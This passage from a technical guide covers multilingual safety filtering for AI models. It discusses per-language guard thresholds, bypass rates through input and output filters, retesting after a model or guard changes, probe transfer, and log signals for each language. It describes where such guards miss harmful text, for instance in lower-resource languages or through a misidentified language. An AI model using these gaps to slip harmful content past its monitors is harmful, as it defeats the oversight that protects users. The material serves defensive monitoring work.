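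The gate's check on replies has to enforce the language limit, because an instruction to the model isn't enough. The limit doesn't help with the input filter or the tools an agent uses, and it suits only people who can read the permitted languages. It works best as a temporary measure where many users are bilingual.

### Setting a threshold for each language

A guard's blocking threshold that works in English may let harmful text through in other languages, because the guard may score it lower than equally harmful English text.

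Studies of other automated decision systems show how this happens. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), researchers used 1,000 English items to set a confidence threshold above which decisions should reach a target accuracy. Accuracy in English was about one point above the target, so any language that fell further than that below English missed it. The usual measure of whether the confidence scores were accurate still looked good. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) warns that thresholds validated only in English give speakers of lower-resource languages less reliable decisions, with no sign of a problem.

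*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends setting each language's threshold separately, never on pooled data. Suppose an operator does this for T, an invented language. The guard's English threshold is 0.5, which gives 92% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. The table shows the results that different thresholds would give on 10,000 messages in T, 100 of them harmful.

| Threshold in T | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
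|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 1% | 40 | 99 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 4% | 20 | 396 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 12% | 10 | 1,188 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 35% | 4 | 3,465 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 blocks about 15 more harmless messages for each extra harmful one it catches. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 blocks 79 more harmless messages for each extra harmful one. If the operator requires a recall of at least 90% and a false-positive rate of at most 5%, no threshold meets both requirements, and the guard itself has to improve.

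A new threshold can therefore fix a guard that ranks messages correctly but scores them all too low, though not one that confuses harmful messages with harmless ones. A guard with a high AUROC can still have this problem, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including unusable ones. Balani and Panda cite a test in which ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, highlights a low false-positive rate only if recall is at least 50%, so a guard that misses most harmful messages isn't singled out for raising few false alarms.

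Requests and answers may need different thresholds too. *YuFeng-XGuard* compares the looser and stricter settings of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. On RTP-LX, the stricter setting raised F1 for requests from 48.9 to 84.8 but lowered it for answers from 87.1 to 78.9. An operator who uses one setting of that guard for both requests and answers could lose accuracy on one of them.

The operator needs labelled examples in each language to choose a threshold, and should test it on separate examples. Even with 200 harmful test examples, a measured recall of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of 85.1% to 93.4%. For languages with too few examples, the operator can send borderline messages to human reviewers. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* advises planning the number of reviewers separately for each language, and collecting more training data when the review rate is high.

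The guard also relies on the language identifier to select a threshold, so a misidentified language may lead it to apply the wrong one. When the identifier can't distinguish between two languages, the guard can use the lower of their thresholds, which is stricter.

### Retesting when a layer changes

Replacing the protected model can open a coverage gap even if the filters stay the same. Suppose the input filter misses 60% of harmful requests in some language and the output filter misses half of the harmful answers. The old model handles the language poorly and gives usable help with only 5% of the harmful requests that reach it, so the stack's bypass rate is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1.5%. If the new model gives usable help with 40%, the bypass rate rises to 12%.

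| What changed | How a gap can open | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | It understands more languages, refuses less or replies in other languages | Ability and refusals in every language, the output filter on the new answers, and the whole stack |
| Guard or threshold | Recall falls or false positives rise in some languages | Paired tests, thresholds by language, and the whole stack where a gap exists |
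| Language identifier | Messages get different labels, and so a different route or threshold | The gate's catch rate for each kind of text, and how many messages change route |

The retest after a model change should include English and other well-covered languages, because Zhang and colleagues found that rarer languages aren't always less safe.

A probe needs particular attention because it reads numbers that change with the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on four base models (models before their final training as assistants) separated harmful from harmless requests about as well on two successors of each, which is fairly reassuring. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), researchers moved another kind of probe the opposite way, from the finished assistant to its base model, and its AUROC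 fell from 0.94 to 0.72 for a Mistral model and from 1.00 to 0.70 for a Llama model.

Even the probes that transferred well between models needed a new threshold for each dataset, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The operator should therefore recheck a probe's accuracy and reset its threshold with every new version of the model.

Providers can also update a hosted model or guard without the operator noticing. The operator can detect this by running a small fixed set of requests every week, such as 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones in each language. If the guard misses 12 harmful requests it used to catch and catches 2 it used to miss, McNemar's statistic is (10 − 1)² ÷ 14, or 5.8, which is above the usual cut-off of 3.84. In 40 languages, chance alone could produce about two false alarms a week, so the operator should repeat the test before acting on one.

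### What to log in each language

Between tests, live traffic can reveal problems. The operator should log four signals for each language, counting input filter blocks separately from output filter blocks.

| Signal | What a sudden rise could mean | What a sudden fall could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | More harmful traffic, a stricter guard, or a news event that has filled ordinary messages with alarming words | A weaker guard, or messages taking a different route |
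| Model's refusal rate | The input filter is missing more, or a new model refuses too readily | A new model complies more often, or the input filter is stopping more requests first |
| Appeals against blocks | The guard is blocking more harmless messages | Fewer wrongful blocks, a broken appeal form, or users who have given up |
| Share of text that the identifier can't label | A new group of users, more mixed-language text, or attempts to evade the gate | The identifier has begun forcing labels onto text it doesn't recognise |

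The operator should also log how many appeals succeed, because a rise in successful appeals is much better evidence of wrongful blocking than a rise in complaints. The appeal form has to be available in the user's language, or there may be no appeals in a language with many wrongful blocks.

Weekly block rates are noisy for languages with few messages. If a language has 500 messages a week and a normal block rate of 2%, the operator should expect 10 blocks, but chance alone could produce anything from 4 to 17. Twenty blocks in one week would therefore be worth investigating, while 14 would not. Combining several weeks of data makes the rate steadier but delays the warning.

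None of the four signals directly measures how many harmful messages got through. Appeals, for instance, come only from people whose messages the service blocked. To find missed harm, speakers of the language have to read some of the messages that passed. A purely random sample is inefficient because few of those messages are harmful, only about one in 500 in language T with a threshold of 0.3. Reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold should find missed harm faster, but reviewers still need a random sample of those the guard scored as clearly safe.

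The signals are most useful together. If the output filter blocks twice as many answers after a model upgrade while the input filter's block rate stays the same, the new model is probably complying more often. In a language the output filter doesn't cover, the same change might leave that filter's block rate flat, and a fall in the model's refusals may be the only sign in the log.
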